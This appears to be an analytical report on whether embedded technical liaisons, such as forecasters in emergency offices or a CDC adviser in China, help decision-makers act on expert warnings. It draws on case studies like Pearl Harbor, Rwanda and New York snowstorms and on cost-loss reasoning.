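# Whether embedded technical liaison staff change how decision-makers act on expert warnings

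## What an embedded liaison is, and what would count as making a difference

An embedded liaison is a technical specialist who works day to day inside a decision-maker's organisation and whose duties include sharing expert knowledge with it. Weather services place forecasters in emergency management offices, public health agencies post epidemiologists to their foreign counterparts, and in 2026 outside evaluators began to work inside companies that develop AI. Those who pay for such posts hope that an organisation will understand expert warnings better, and act on them more readily, if the expert works there. This hope is plausible, but it is also convenient, because adding a liaison is easier than changing who has the power to decide.

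In this report, a warning is an expert's statement that a harm is likely enough to call for action now. This includes an engineer's statement that a particular dam may fail this week, but not a map of long-term earthquake risk. The decision-maker is the person or body with the power to take the protective action, such as a mayor who can order an evacuation. The host is the organisation where the liaison works, and the sending body is the expert organisation that employs or supports the liaison. The host may not be the decision-maker. For example, a liaison may work in a technical agency while a cabinet or provincial governor has the power to act. The warning must then still reach the decision-maker, even if the host understands it perfectly.

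### Liaisons and neighbouring roles

Several other arrangements put experts in touch with people who decide. Three questions tell them apart.

| Role | Where do they work? | Who employs them? | Whom must they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded liaison | Inside the host, day to day | Usually the sending body; sometimes the host, with the sending body behind them | The host, and often the sending body |
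| Visiting adviser | At their own institution, with short visits | Their own institution | Whoever invited them |
| Advisory committee | In periodic meetings | The members' own institutions | The body that appointed the committee |
| In-house expert | Inside the organisation | The organisation itself | Their line manager |
| Inspector | On site, for a day or (like some bank examiners) for years | A regulator | The regulator |
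| Knowledge broker, who links researchers with users of research | On either side, or in between | Either side, or a third party | Nobody in particular |

An inspector and a liaison may work in the same building for years, but the inspector has to report findings to the regulator and can do so without the host's goodwill. A liaison loses most of their usefulness if the host stops talking to them. An in-house expert's career depends on the organisation they may have to contradict.

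Actual posts are less tidy than the table. Kneale, Stansfield and colleagues (2024) mapped 229 evaluations of embedded researchers, whose job is to help an organisation do and use research, and found 108 different terms for the role. Their paper, *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings*, counts a desk in the building, membership of the host's team and attendance at its staff meetings as separate kinds of embeddedness, and has another category for failed attempts at embedding. Employment is just as hard to classify. An earlier review, *The role of embedded research in quality improvement*, used a working definition that required ties to both a university and the host, but five of its articles did not discuss such ties, and in another the researchers had no academic affiliation while in post.

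In *The role of embedded public health researchers in local government*, Dowling, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe their own posts as five embedded researchers in English local government. Three had academic employers, two worked for a council, and none spent more than one day a week on council premises. "Day to day" therefore has to mean regular working contact, with or without a desk. Most of these researchers would count as liaisons only in part, because their duties centred on evaluation and research capacity and did not include warning anyone of imminent harm.

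### Using a warning and acting on it

The standard account of what it would mean for a liaison to succeed comes from Carol Weiss, who studied the role of social research in American government. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven senses in which officials may use research, and later writers commonly work with three. Instrumental use means that the research helps settle a decision. Conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, means that it changes how people understand a problem. Symbolic use means that officials cite it to support something they have already decided, which may be to do nothing.

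Suppose a hydrologist in a city's emergency office warns that the river will probably overflow its banks on Thursday. If the mayor evacuates the riverside streets because of the warning, the mayor's use of it is instrumental. If the mayor evacuates no one but stops believing that the levees make flooding impossible, the use is conceptual. If the mayor had already planned to close the riverside road for repairs and quotes the forecast to answer shopkeepers' complaints about the closure, the use is symbolic.

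Only the evacuation is plainly a case of acting on the warning. Landry ties instrumental use to decisions "that would not have been made otherwise". This is the right condition because it excludes the closing of the shopkeepers' road, which would have happened anyway. The mayor's new view of the levees is harder to classify. It doesn't help anyone on Thursday, but it may lead to an evacuation next spring, and it counts if and when that happens.

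This standard suits warnings because they have deadlines. If officials understand the problem better only after the flood, they have failed to respond to the warning, however useful that understanding is later. The standard would be too strict for education or housing policy. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the habit of picturing research use as a single official who has a question, looks for evidence and applies it. Weiss argued in 1977, in a passage that Conaway quotes, that officials turn to research more to get their bearings on a problem than to find solutions.

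The distinction matters because evaluations of embedded staff tend to measure the conceptual kind. Dowling and colleagues propose markers of change that include trust in the researcher's expertise, wider networks and more critical thinking. These may well be steps towards better decisions, but a host can show all of them and still ignore a warning. Kneale and colleagues conclude that researchers in the field have yet to work out which outcomes to measure.

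Counting how often the host acts is not an adequate measure either, because protective action has a cost that some warnings do not justify. Suppose that closing a flood barrier costs £1 million and prevents a loss of £20 million if the flood comes. Closing it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood exceeds one in twenty, or 5%. This is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which protective action is worth its cost. If forecasters put the chance at 10%, closing the barrier is warranted, although the river will not flood on nine such nights in ten. If they put it at 2%, closing is not warranted, and a liaison who persuades the operator to do it has made the decision worse, even if the river floods that night.

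An action is warranted if the knowledge available at the time justified it, whatever happened afterwards. A liaison makes a difference when the host takes a warranted action it would otherwise have missed, or forgoes an unwarranted one it would otherwise have taken. Judging either case requires an estimate of what the host would have done without the liaison.

### The American adviser in Beijing

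That view is hard to get, as a much-disputed case from public health shows. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the United States had ended the post of Linda Quick, a medical epidemiologist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who worked inside China's disease control agency, the China CDC. She left in July 2019 after learning that the post would end in September. The first officially recorded Covid-19 patient fell ill in Wuhan on 8 December.

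Quick was resident adviser to a Chinese programme that trains field epidemiologists, the people who investigate outbreaks. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* describes the CDC's usual model, in which such an adviser guides the training in a new programme's first few years; the Chinese programme dated from 2001. The job did bring early news of outbreaks, but as a by-product. Robert Fontaine, who held the post earlier, received a Chinese state honour in 2007 for helping to detect and investigate clusters of unexplained pneumonia. The post fits the definition of a liaison only in part, because Quick's duty was to bring expertise to the host, while the later dispute was about information that might have reached decision-makers in Washington.

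Before 30 December she would probably have learned little from the host's head office. China had built a national reporting network after the SARS epidemic of 2002–03 so that Beijing could see local cases directly, but the political scientist Dali Yang told China Books Review (2024) that nobody used it for the first reports. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports instead that laboratory results did enter the disease control system in December but drew no adequate response. Either way, the China CDC's director, George Gao, did not learn of the outbreak until late on 30 December, from social media, according to Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), which draws on Yang's book. The American CDC read of it in a public bulletin dated the same day.

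She had a better chance of hearing about the outbreak from former trainees. The Japan Times (2020) reported that the wider partnership had helped to train more than 2,500 Chinese public health staff. Wuhan clinicians had notified local disease control centres by 27 December, and a former trainee might have telephoned her. Bao-Ping Zhu, who held the post from 2007 to 2011, told Reuters that an embedded expert often hears of outbreaks early through friendships of this kind.

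In the three weeks after 30 December, the host knew much that it did not publish. Its staff reached Wuhan on 31 December, and it raised its emergency level on 6 January and again on 15 January without announcing either change. The Chinese authorities did not acknowledge spread between people until 20 January. An American in the office would have had a fair chance of noticing an emergency on that scale, but it is less clear what she would have heard about contagion. One investigator from Beijing publicly ruled out wide spread through holiday travel, and another recalled that everyone suspected contagion but that the field results were inconclusive. The figures given to these visiting experts omitted infected medical workers, and two cases that Wuhan clinicians entered in the national system on 9 January disappeared from it.

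She could have told her Chinese colleagues, but they had little power to act. Yang (2026) describes a state where authority is divided by territory and reports pass through several layers, and even the head of the National Health Commission lacked the political weight to challenge officials in Wuhan. She could also have told the CDC's headquarters, but its director, Robert Redfield, was already in direct contact with Gao. According to The Japan Times, which relied on two people familiar with Redfield's version, an agitated Gao told him on 8 January that the virus was spreading between people. Neither man publicly raised the alarm. If the account is right, the head of the sending body knew the most important fact twelve days before the Chinese public did, and a resident adviser could have corroborated it and perhaps given him a few more days' notice.

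Washington could have used those days to prepare tests and buy masks sooner, or to press harder for access to Wuhan, but the record of late January gives some reason to doubt that it would have. *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by majority staff of the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, describes what happened. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, heard from Chinese scientists that the virus was spreading far beyond Wuhan and that roughly half of cases showed no symptoms. He briefed the president almost at once. The government restricted travel from China within days, but it did not attempt wide-scale mitigation inside the United States until 16 March. An earlier and vaguer warning from a training adviser might have had no more effect.

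The US government denied that the post mattered. The CDC told The Washington Times (2020) that the position had been due to end in 2017, that the administration had extended it by two years for a handover, and that China's restrictions on sharing information explained the lack of early news. John Ullyot, a spokesman for the National Security Council, said that even a hundred people in China would have made no difference. That is too strong, because Gao's call to Redfield shows that some news did get out through personal ties. But the call also weakens the critics' case, because this tie worked by telephone. These witnesses all had a stake in the question, because the administration had closed the post and Zhu had once held it. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist with a less obvious stake, thought the adviser probably would not have made a big difference.

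We cannot settle whether Quick's post mattered, and more documents might not settle it. For it to have mattered, Quick had to learn something early and pass it to someone with power, and that person had to act where they otherwise would not have. If each step had a 50% chance given the one before, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If each had an 80% chance, it is about 51%. Nobody has the evidence to say where in that range the figures fall.

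Other CDC posts in China disappeared too. CDC figures obtained for *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) show that the agency's staff there fell from 47 in March 2019 to 14 by December, in the middle of a trade war. An adviser who had stayed would have worked among colleagues with new reasons for caution. Hindsight also makes any early step look better than it would have at the time. On 31 December, public reports described 27 cases of pneumonia and did not mention a new virus. That was enough to justify urgent questions and work on a test, but hardly enough to close schools.

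### The argument for embedding

A single case cannot support a general conclusion, so it helps to break the argument for embedding into five claims that one can check separately. The full argument holds only if all five are true.

1. **Warnings often fail at the receiving end.** The expert gives a sound warning in time, and the decision-maker misunderstands it, doubts it or sets it aside. Where the expert knowledge was missing in the first place, or the decision-maker understood the warning and preferred the risk, a better channel does not address the fault.

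2. **Being on the spot makes warnings clearer and earlier.** A liaison knows which decisions are pending and what the host's staff will misread, and can speak before a formal bulletin is ready.

3. **Familiarity earns warnings more weight.** People who have worked beside a specialist for months take that specialist's word more seriously than a stranger's. For the host's decisions to improve, they must do so most when the specialist is right.

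4. **The liaison keeps warning when it is unwelcome.** Months of shared work may also bring capture, the process by which a liaison comes to share the host's interests and softens or withholds bad news. The closeness behind the third premise is therefore a threat to this one.

5. **The warning reaches someone able to act.** Either the decision-maker hears the liaison directly, or the liaison has standing, meaning formal rights such as a seat at a meeting or an appeal to a higher level, that will carry the warning there.

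## Whether warnings fail because of how they are received

The first premise is that warnings often fail because of how officials receive them. Testing it requires finding out how many of the warnings that officials ignore are sound, meaning that they would justify action, and at what stage sound warnings fail.

### The steps from a warning to an action

Four things have to happen before a sound warning leads to action. It must reach the decision-maker, which is often a whole body such as a ministry or a board. Before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, for example, engineers' objections did not reach the officials with the final say. Someone in the decision-making body must then understand what may happen, how likely it is and by when. That person must also believe the warning. Psychologists measure something close to this as the weight of advice, which is how far people move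 from their own first estimate towards an adviser's. Finally, the warning must reach someone able to act, because the official it convinces may lack the authority, money or time.

In an invented example, a sound warning reaches the decision-maker with probability 0.8, the recipient understands it with probability 0.7 and believes it with probability 0.5, and it then reaches someone able to act with probability 0.6. Multiplying these gives 0.168, so only about 17% of sound warnings lead to action, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

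If a liaison raised understanding to 0.9 and belief to 0.7 and changed nothing else, the product would rise to about 30%.

| Out of 100 sound warnings | Without a liaison | With a liaison |
|---|---|---|
| Never reach the decision-maker | 20 | 20 |
| Arrive, but nobody understands them | 24 | 8 |
| Make sense to the recipient, who doubts them | 28 | 22 |
| Convince the recipient, but nobody is able to act | 11 | 20 |
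| Lead to action | 17 | 30 |

The liaison nearly doubles both the number of successes and the number of warnings that convince someone who can't act on them. Giving every convinced official the power to act would raise the success rate to 28% without a liaison.

The gain from a liaison also depends on what share of warnings the liaison passes on. If warnings now reach the host only through the liaison, the host acts on 30% of those passed on. It acts on fewer warnings than before if the liaison passes on less than about 56% of them (0.168 divided by 0.302). A host can avoid most of this danger by keeping the old route open. A warning that the liaison keeps back then still has its original 17% chance of being acted on, unless the host's staff take the liaison's silence as reassurance.

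In the example, the steps are independent, so helping more officials understand a warning doesn't change how likely those who understand it are to believe it. In practice, the officials who already understand warnings may be the most inclined to take them seriously. If officials who understand a warning only because of a liaison believe it half as often as the others, the gain from better understanding alone is half as large. Success at one step can also make success at another more likely, because an official who believes a warning will look harder for someone with the power to act on it.

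### When ignoring a warning is correct

Real hosts also receive unsound warnings, which they do well to ignore. Meteorologists use a simple cost-loss model to tell sound warnings from unsound ones. Let *C* be the cost of protection, *L* the loss it would prevent, and *p* the probability of the harm. A host that protects itself pays *C* whatever happens, while one that does not has an expected loss of *pL*. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. The flood barrier's action threshold of 5% came from a cost of 1 and a loss of 20.

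Suppose the barrier's operator receives 100 calls to close it over some years, each on a night with a 3% chance of a flood. Closing it every time costs 100. Ignoring every call leads on average to three floods and a total loss of 60, which leaves the operator better off by 40. But after each flood, an inquiry will find on file an expert's warning that the operator ignored.

The threshold depends on the action. If emptying a hospital costs 5 and prevents a loss of 20, the threshold is 25%, so the 10% chance of flooding that justifies closing the barrier does not justify emptying the hospital. An expert who knows the river but not the hospital cannot tell whether the hospital's refusal to evacuate is a mistake. The model is also crude, because it puts lives, money and reputation on a single scale and assumes that the decision-maker cares only about the average result. A town that could not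 recover from even one flood has good reason to act when the chance is below 5%.

Being right most of the time does not justify dismissing warnings either. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) repeats a story about a man who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues predicted war every year, and he always told them they were mistaken. "I was only wrong twice", he is supposed to have said. Two wars in 47 years is about 4% a year. If each year's preparation for war had cost a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, the long-run rate alone would not have justified it. If it had cost a hundredth, he would have been wrong to discourage it in any year, including the peaceful ones.

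Experts must decide when to warn. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models an intelligence analyst who has seen some signals and must either alert the decision-maker now or wait to learn more. The analyst revises the probabilities of the possible scenarios as signals come in. Waiting may show that there is no danger, but it also leaves less time for protective action to work. Some warnings therefore arrive too late because the sender took a reasonable gamble, and no change in how they were received would have helped.

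### Where warnings have failed

Much of the failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor came before anyone had a clear warning to ignore. Wohlstetter (1962) argues in *Pearl Harbor* that Japan could surprise a government that was reading its top-secret codes because the signs of an attack lay among a mass of incomplete and conflicting data, which she called noise. As History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but other reports suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Analysts could not tell which mattered. Reception played a part too, because earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win. A liaison might have argued with the planners, but could not have given them a conclusion that the analysts had not reached.

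The other case is the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, had noticed how often commentators claim after a disaster that those in power disregarded good warnings. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) gives the genocide as one of his most striking examples. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Warning about War*, tested the claim on Rwanda and three later conflicts, in Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. They looked at warnings to the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations, including those from journalists and aid groups as well as officials.

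The chapter on Rwanda, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, separates indications, such as a report of rising violence, from warnings, which have to persuade someone. Most of the sources that earlier writers had cited as warnings did not contain one, and together they gave a more ambiguous picture than those writers claimed. The chapter concludes that a lack of persuasive communication was as much of a problem as a lack of will to respond. The final chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, reports a similar problem in other conflicts, where most analyses of foreign politics either were not presented as warnings, hedged the warning heavily, or buried it in routine reporting.

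This is a problem for the first premise, which assumes that the expert has already given a sound warning. It is less of a problem for the use of liaisons, who might press an analyst to say outright whether a paragraph on page nine is meant to make someone act. But that would improve how experts send warnings, and it would not help when the experts themselves did not know what was coming.

Betts argues that the major failures of attack warning owe more to leaders' psychology than to analysts' failure to detect the relevant facts, and that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. One example is the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973. The Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May of that year than it did in October. According to the strategist Michael Handel, who told Betts about it privately, the false alarm in May damaged the credibility of the chief of staff,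 David Elazar. When Elazar challenged the intelligence officers again in October, he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, it suggests that closeness to decision-makers may not be enough to overcome an earlier false alarm, since few advisers are closer to the decision than a chief of staff.

After the October 1973 war, proposals for reform in Israel included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Betts points out that the United States already had a counterpart to each proposed reform, including the Director of Central Intelligence, and still failed to foresee the war. He also shows how fixing one failure can cause another. In 1973, officials disregarded raw signs of attack because finished analyses had played down the danger. In 1974, a preference for the latest raw reports over finished analysis contributed to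 the failure to anticipate the Cyprus crisis. A liaison who responded to the 1973 failure by urging officials to rely on raw reports might have made the 1974 failure worse.

Betts concludes that organisational reforms cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures. Even if that is true, liaisons may still be worth having. In the invented example above, the liaison nearly doubled the number of successes, although 70% of sound warnings still failed. Anyone who studied only the failures would have missed the improvement.

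The three later conflicts suggest what makes recipients believe a warning. *Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness*, the chapter on the Georgian war of 2008, examines whether EU member states noticed each warning, accepted it and prepared to act. Warnings about Abkhazia, one of Georgia's two separatist regions, had some success a few months before the war. Warnings about South Ossetia, the other region, had different results, and their effect varied between countries. Because the facts were relatively easy to establish, the authors attribute these differences to what each government already feared and wanted, the track records of those who gave the warnings, and suspicions of national bias.

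The same suspicion reappeared before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. According to *Warning within EU Institutions and the Ukrainian-Russian Conflict of 2013–2014*, some senior ministers warned their peers, but the warnings were few and late. Other crises were taking up officials' attention, reliable intelligence was scarce, and the message contradicted existing policy. The EU's new diplomatic service was partly unable and partly unwilling to persuade the European Commission, which was handling the trade agreement with Ukraine. Liaisons may face a similar problem, because a host that suspects the sending body of having its own agenda may also discount its liaison.

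Darfur is the success among the four cases. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* credits much of it to Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development, and Mukesh Kapila, the United Nations coordinator in Sudan. Both were credible and willing to repeat themselves, try other channels when one failed and risk their careers. Their influence still varied over time and between organisations. Both were also senior officials, not junior specialists on loan. Trust in the source mattered a good deal, and outsiders could earn it. Duck of Minerva's *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011), an earlier report on the same research project, notes that decision-makers were as likely to respond to favourite journalists or aid organisations as to their own intelligence agencies.

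Meyer and colleagues conclude with six factors that decide whether a warning persuades: the difficulty of diagnosing the particular case, the political stake in the country concerned, the ability and credibility of insiders who warn, the involvement of a few highly credible outsiders, competition from other business, and the biases of existing policy. A liaison can directly improve the insiders' ability and credibility and may help a warning compete for attention, but has little control over the other factors.

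So the first premise is true of only some important warnings. Four foreign policy conflicts are too few to show what proportion of warnings fails at each step. Foreign policy is also an unusually hard setting, because the people analysts study often try to deceive them. Flood forecasters don't face that problem, so the share of warnings that fail because of how they are received may be quite different in a flood office.

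### Hindsight and the missing false alarms

A more general objection to the evidence that decision-makers ignore good warnings is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how a story ended to overestimate how much anyone could have known beforehand. The report that named Pearl Harbor stands out from the ones that named Panama to readers who know about the attack, but nobody reading them in November 1941 had that knowledge.

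The way researchers choose cases makes this worse. Studies of ignored warnings usually begin with a disaster and work backwards through the files, so they include the warnings that preceded it but miss similar warnings that no disaster followed. They also include few successes. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, observes that a non-event attracts no attention and that analysts can rarely prove a forecast averted a disaster. Some successes even look like errors. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's example of an attacker who cancels an attack because the victim is ready for it, so a correct warning discredits the analysts who gave it.

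False alarms can be very expensive when officials act on them. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, compared three apparent cases of doing too little with three of doing too much. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities followed guidance that aircraft should avoid ash in any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80% within three days. The closure disrupted travel for 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. The authorities then changed how they measured ash and began to let aircraft fly again. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the World Health Organization predicted the spread of the virus well but was slow to recognise and announce that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu. Many countries over-reacted as a result.

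The third case, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shows why the outcome is a poor guide to whether a warning was sound. American intelligence wrongly estimated that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Betts nevertheless called this "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available" in a later book, reviewed in The American Interest (2007). Meyer also thinks the intelligence assessments were mostly correct given the information available, and blames politicians for selecting and distorting them. He considers the invasion out of proportion to the threat.

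Meyer says that nobody knows whether over-reaction or under-reaction is more common, and that research has concentrated on under-reaction. One of his explanations is that bodies that specialise in a single kind of risk, such as health agencies or air traffic authorities, tend to overlook the burdens their precautions place on everyone else. A host that takes in one specialist from one such body may come to overlook them too. But all six of Meyer's cases are apparent failures, so his comparison cannot show whether the same habits were present when governments got things right, and he offers his explanations as hypotheses for others to test.

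The objection undermines the word "often" in the first premise, because a collection of disasters does not show how often sound warnings fail or how many unsound ones officials rightly ignored. It does not show that decision-makers receive warnings well. Elazar's colleagues did discount him when he was right, and the suspicion of national bias was already present before the annexation of Crimea.

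### How a study could meet the objection

A study could collect warnings before anyone knows how they will turn out. Researchers would choose a set of hosts and a period, and log every warning that experts issue, including those that come to nothing. They would record each warning's stated probability, the protective action on offer, its cost and the loss it would prevent, and use these to determine which warnings are above the action threshold. They would then track where each warning stopped, and replace the invented figures of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 with measured ones.

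For older cases, researchers could give the original documents to judges who do not know the outcome and ask whether they contain a warning and whether it would justify action. Mixing in files from potential crises that never developed would keep the judges from assuming that disaster followed. This would not work for Rwanda or Pearl Harbor, which any competent judge would recognise, but it might work for lesser-known floods, bank failures and disease outbreaks.

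To test liaisons, the study would have to compare similar hosts with and without one, and count responses to weak warnings as well as strong ones. Suppose a group of hosts receives 100 strong warnings, each of a 20% chance of harm, and 1,000 weak ones, each of a 2% chance, with a cost of 1 for acting and a loss of 20 from harm, as before. Acting on a strong warning costs 1 and avoids an expected loss of 4, a net saving of 3. Acting on a weak one costs 1 and avoids an expected loss of 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. Liaisons who raise the number of strong warnings acted on from 17 to 30 save the hosts 39. If they also make the hosts more nervous, so that the hosts act on 65 more weak warnings, the added losses cancel that saving, but a study that counted only responses to strong warnings would still report a success.

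Weather services are the natural place to start because many of their forecasts include a probability and can be checked within days. Intelligence agencies would be much harder to study because much of their record is secret, and heavily hedged reports contain no probability that a researcher could compare with the threshold.

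## Whether being on the spot makes a warning clearer and more timely

The second premise is that a specialist who works beside the decision-maker gives clearer and earlier warnings than one who works elsewhere. American weather forecasters are a good test case, because they have worked inside air traffic centres since the late 1970s and alongside wildfire crews for much longer. But they can also brief the same people by telephone, so a fair test has to compare telephone briefings with those given in person. Very little of the evidence includes that comparison.

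### Distance and translation

Thomas Allen, a management researcher at MIT, asked engineers and scientists in research laboratories whom they talked to about technical work, and compared their answers with how far apart they sat. He reported in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977) that the chance of two of them talking at least once a week fell steeply over the first few metres and had almost levelled off by about 30 metres. Phone calls did not make up the difference, because people also phone most often the colleagues they see most often, as Allen and Gunter Henn reported in *The Organization and Architecture of Innovation* (2007).

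This pattern may arise partly because organisations seat together people who already need to talk. Allen also counted conversations rather than measuring whether anyone understood them.

Michael Tushman's research found that groups develop their own shorthand and priorities, which makes it easy for them to misread information from outsiders. *Boundary Spanning Individuals* (1981), which he wrote with Thomas Scanlan, describes a two-step transfer in which someone gathers information outside the group and then puts it into terms colleagues can use. Only a few people did both, and they had strong contacts inside and outside the group. A forecaster on the first day in an emergency office has the outside contacts but not yet the inside ones, so if Tushman and Scanlan are right, the benefit of a placement should grow with time.

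### What a placed forecaster does

The US National Weather Service calls helping officials interpret a forecast "decision support". Its *Impact-Based Decision Support Services for NWS Core Partners* (2023) lists three ways of giving a host dedicated support: remotely, through a visit during an event, or through a permanent post on the host's premises. Only the permanent post makes the forecaster an embedded liaison, so evidence that decision support works does not by itself show that embedding works.

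A liaison's job starts with learning what the host has to decide. Ogren and Runk (2012), then at the agency's training centre, explained this to emergency managers in *Impact-Based Decision Support Services*. Ogren admitted that he had spent years trying to turn emergency managers into meteorologists, when forecasters should have been learning the managers' language. An inch of snow during a big city's rush hour can cause hundreds of accidents, while four inches late on a Saturday night may cause few. Yet under the fixed criteria of the time, the rush-hour inch might barely have qualified for an advisory.

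Kim Runk described how this worked in Joplin, Missouri, after the 2011 tornado. He met the section chiefs running the search and worked out thresholds with them. The police thought it would take 45 minutes to an hour to clear rescuers from the wreckage, and winds as low as 35 to 40 miles an hour could start to blow debris around. Forecasters would not normally issue a special warning for such winds. With those two numbers, a forecaster who expects 35-mile-an-hour gusts at four o'clock can advise the chiefs to start clearing the site by three.

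A warning is timely if it leaves the host enough time to decide and act before the harm occurs. If clearing the site takes an hour, a 40-minute warning is too late, however accurate it is. A forecaster in the room might save time by speaking before the formal bulletin is ready, or by explaining the bulletin so that nobody has to phone to ask what it means.

In air traffic centres, the routine is more regular. *Aviation Weather* (2010), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes forecasters briefing supervisors twice a day. They issue a statement when they expect weather to disrupt traffic in 4 to 12 hours, and a separate warning to help aircrews avoid hazards that will begin within two hours. Staff can also ask them for an explanation at any time.

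A fire forecaster's advice helps decision-makers judge whether to go ahead with a planned burn and how to fight a fire that has started. *Prescott Dispatch and the National Weather Service* (Meola and Roakes, 2024) traces one on-site forecasting arrangement to the 2013 Yarnell Hill fire in Arizona, where 19 firefighters died before a specialist fire forecaster could get there. The weather service has since provided forecasters at the dispatch centre in Prescott, which supports wildfire crews across central and western Arizona. They watch humidity, the chance of thunderstorms, and the direction and strength of the winds that blow out of those storms. Having a forecaster in place before a fire starts removes the travel delay, though advising by telephone would also avoid it.

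Ogren's own experience shows that forecasters can give a timely warning from a distance. When a grain elevator exploded about five miles from the forecast office in Wichita, Kansas, the forecasters stayed at their desks. They saw wind shifts approaching and alerted the search crews in time for them to get out. They needed to know that people were inside a damaged building, but this didn't require sitting next to the person in charge.

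A database can hold some of this knowledge too. Davis and Crockett (2017), in *Impact Based Decision Support and the Impacts Catalog*, describe a system that stores weak points identified by emergency managers and other partners, such as a bridge exposed to crosswinds, along with the weather that would make each one dangerous. This works for weak points that somebody has thought to record, but in Joplin there was no threshold for flying debris until the tornado had created the debris, and someone had to ask the section chiefs about it. The best argument for presence is probably that a forecaster on the spot can find out about decisions that nobody thought to mention.

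### A festival and a fair

Two outdoor concerts allow something close to a comparison. In April 2023, the forecast office in Wakefield, Virginia, had staff to spare and sent a meteorologist to the Virginia Beach emergency operations centre for a music festival. According to Harvey (2025), in *Trump cuts derail plan to put meteorologists on front line of disasters*, everyone expected a thunderstorm at worst, but the storm produced the strongest tornado ever to hit the town and damaged more than 100 homes. The meteorologist helped to spot the tornado early enough for officials to warn residents and evacuate the festival, and nobody died.

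At the Indiana State Fair in August 2011, officials had ten minutes' notice of a severe storm and did not evacuate. Winds brought down the stage, killing seven people and injuring 58. *Embedding Meteorologists and Hydrologists into Emergency Operations* (Malingowski, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) argues that close contact with an on-site or designated meteorologist could have led to a far better outcome. This may be true, but ten minutes is little time to evacuate a concert ground, and the two events differed in many ways besides the presence of a meteorologist. A forecaster watching the same radar in Wakefield might also have seen the tornado and telephoned.

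Dave Topczynski, the director in Virginia Beach, later hired a private weather service because he wanted more on-demand support than the local forecast office could supply. His willingness to pay for more support is better evidence that he valued the help than praise would be. But he was paying for someone who would always answer, and that person need not be in the building.

Embedded staff may help in large part because they are easy to reach. Malingowski and colleagues describe their cases as anecdotal, but in several of them officials could not reach forecasters or did not contact them. In the Colorado floods of September 2013, a few counties could not get through to the weather service at the height of the flooding. During a storm around San Francisco Bay in 1982, some officials were too busy to contact the forecasters or did not know how. Before the Pacific coast storms of December 2007,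 Grays Harbor County in Washington State prepared for gusts of 40 to 60 miles an hour, although forecasts and briefings had mentioned possible hurricane-force gusts. A forecaster in the county's office would very probably have corrected that misunderstanding, but a good telephone call might have done so too.

### The New York storms

The most direct attempt to measure the benefits of decision support is *Impact-Based Decision Support Services and the Socioeconomic Impacts of Winter Storms* (Lazo, Hosterman and colleagues, 2020). It compares two similar snowstorms in New York City, one in December 2010, just before the weather service formalised its decision support, and one in January 2016. Lazo and colleagues conclude that decision support and the precautions that went with it reduced flight cancellations, helped ground transport recover sooner, and made power cuts shorter and less widespread.

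The comparison comes from a larger study, *Social and Economic Effects of Severe Winter Storms* (2017), which the consultancy Abt Associates carried out for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency. The study covered four storms and combined collected data with expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their estimates. Its results therefore rest partly on judgement, and NOAA had an interest in them.

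Better preparation could explain much of the difference. The 2010 storm dropped 20 inches of snow on the city, according to New York City's *NYC's Risk Landscape*. Its aftermath was bad enough that the mayor's office had a review ready by 10 January, and the transit authority and its inspector general each produced their own. *Using the National Weather Service's impact-based decision support services* (Hosterman and colleagues, 2019), a companion article on the same two storms, cites all three. The city also passed several laws on snow in 2011, one of which required the *Snow Preparedness and Response Report* it compiled on the 2016 blizzard. In that report, agencies recorded whether they had taken steps such as spreading salt and hiring extra workers. By 2016, the city had been working under these laws for almost five years.

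Airlines had also changed. Skift's *How airlines have become a lot better at preparing for snow storms* (2013) explains that, after bad publicity over stranded passengers, they had learned to cancel flights early and keep people away from the airport. This makes cancellations hard to interpret, because an airline that heeds a warning cancels flights in advance. The 2016 storm was still disruptive. OAG's *The first (and hopefully the worst and last) of 2016's Winter Storms* (2016) reports 6,754 cancellations at New York's airports over five days, about 40% of the schedule.

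The timing of the 2016 storm may also have helped. It was at its worst on a Saturday, while the 2010 storm began on the Sunday after Christmas and ran into Monday.

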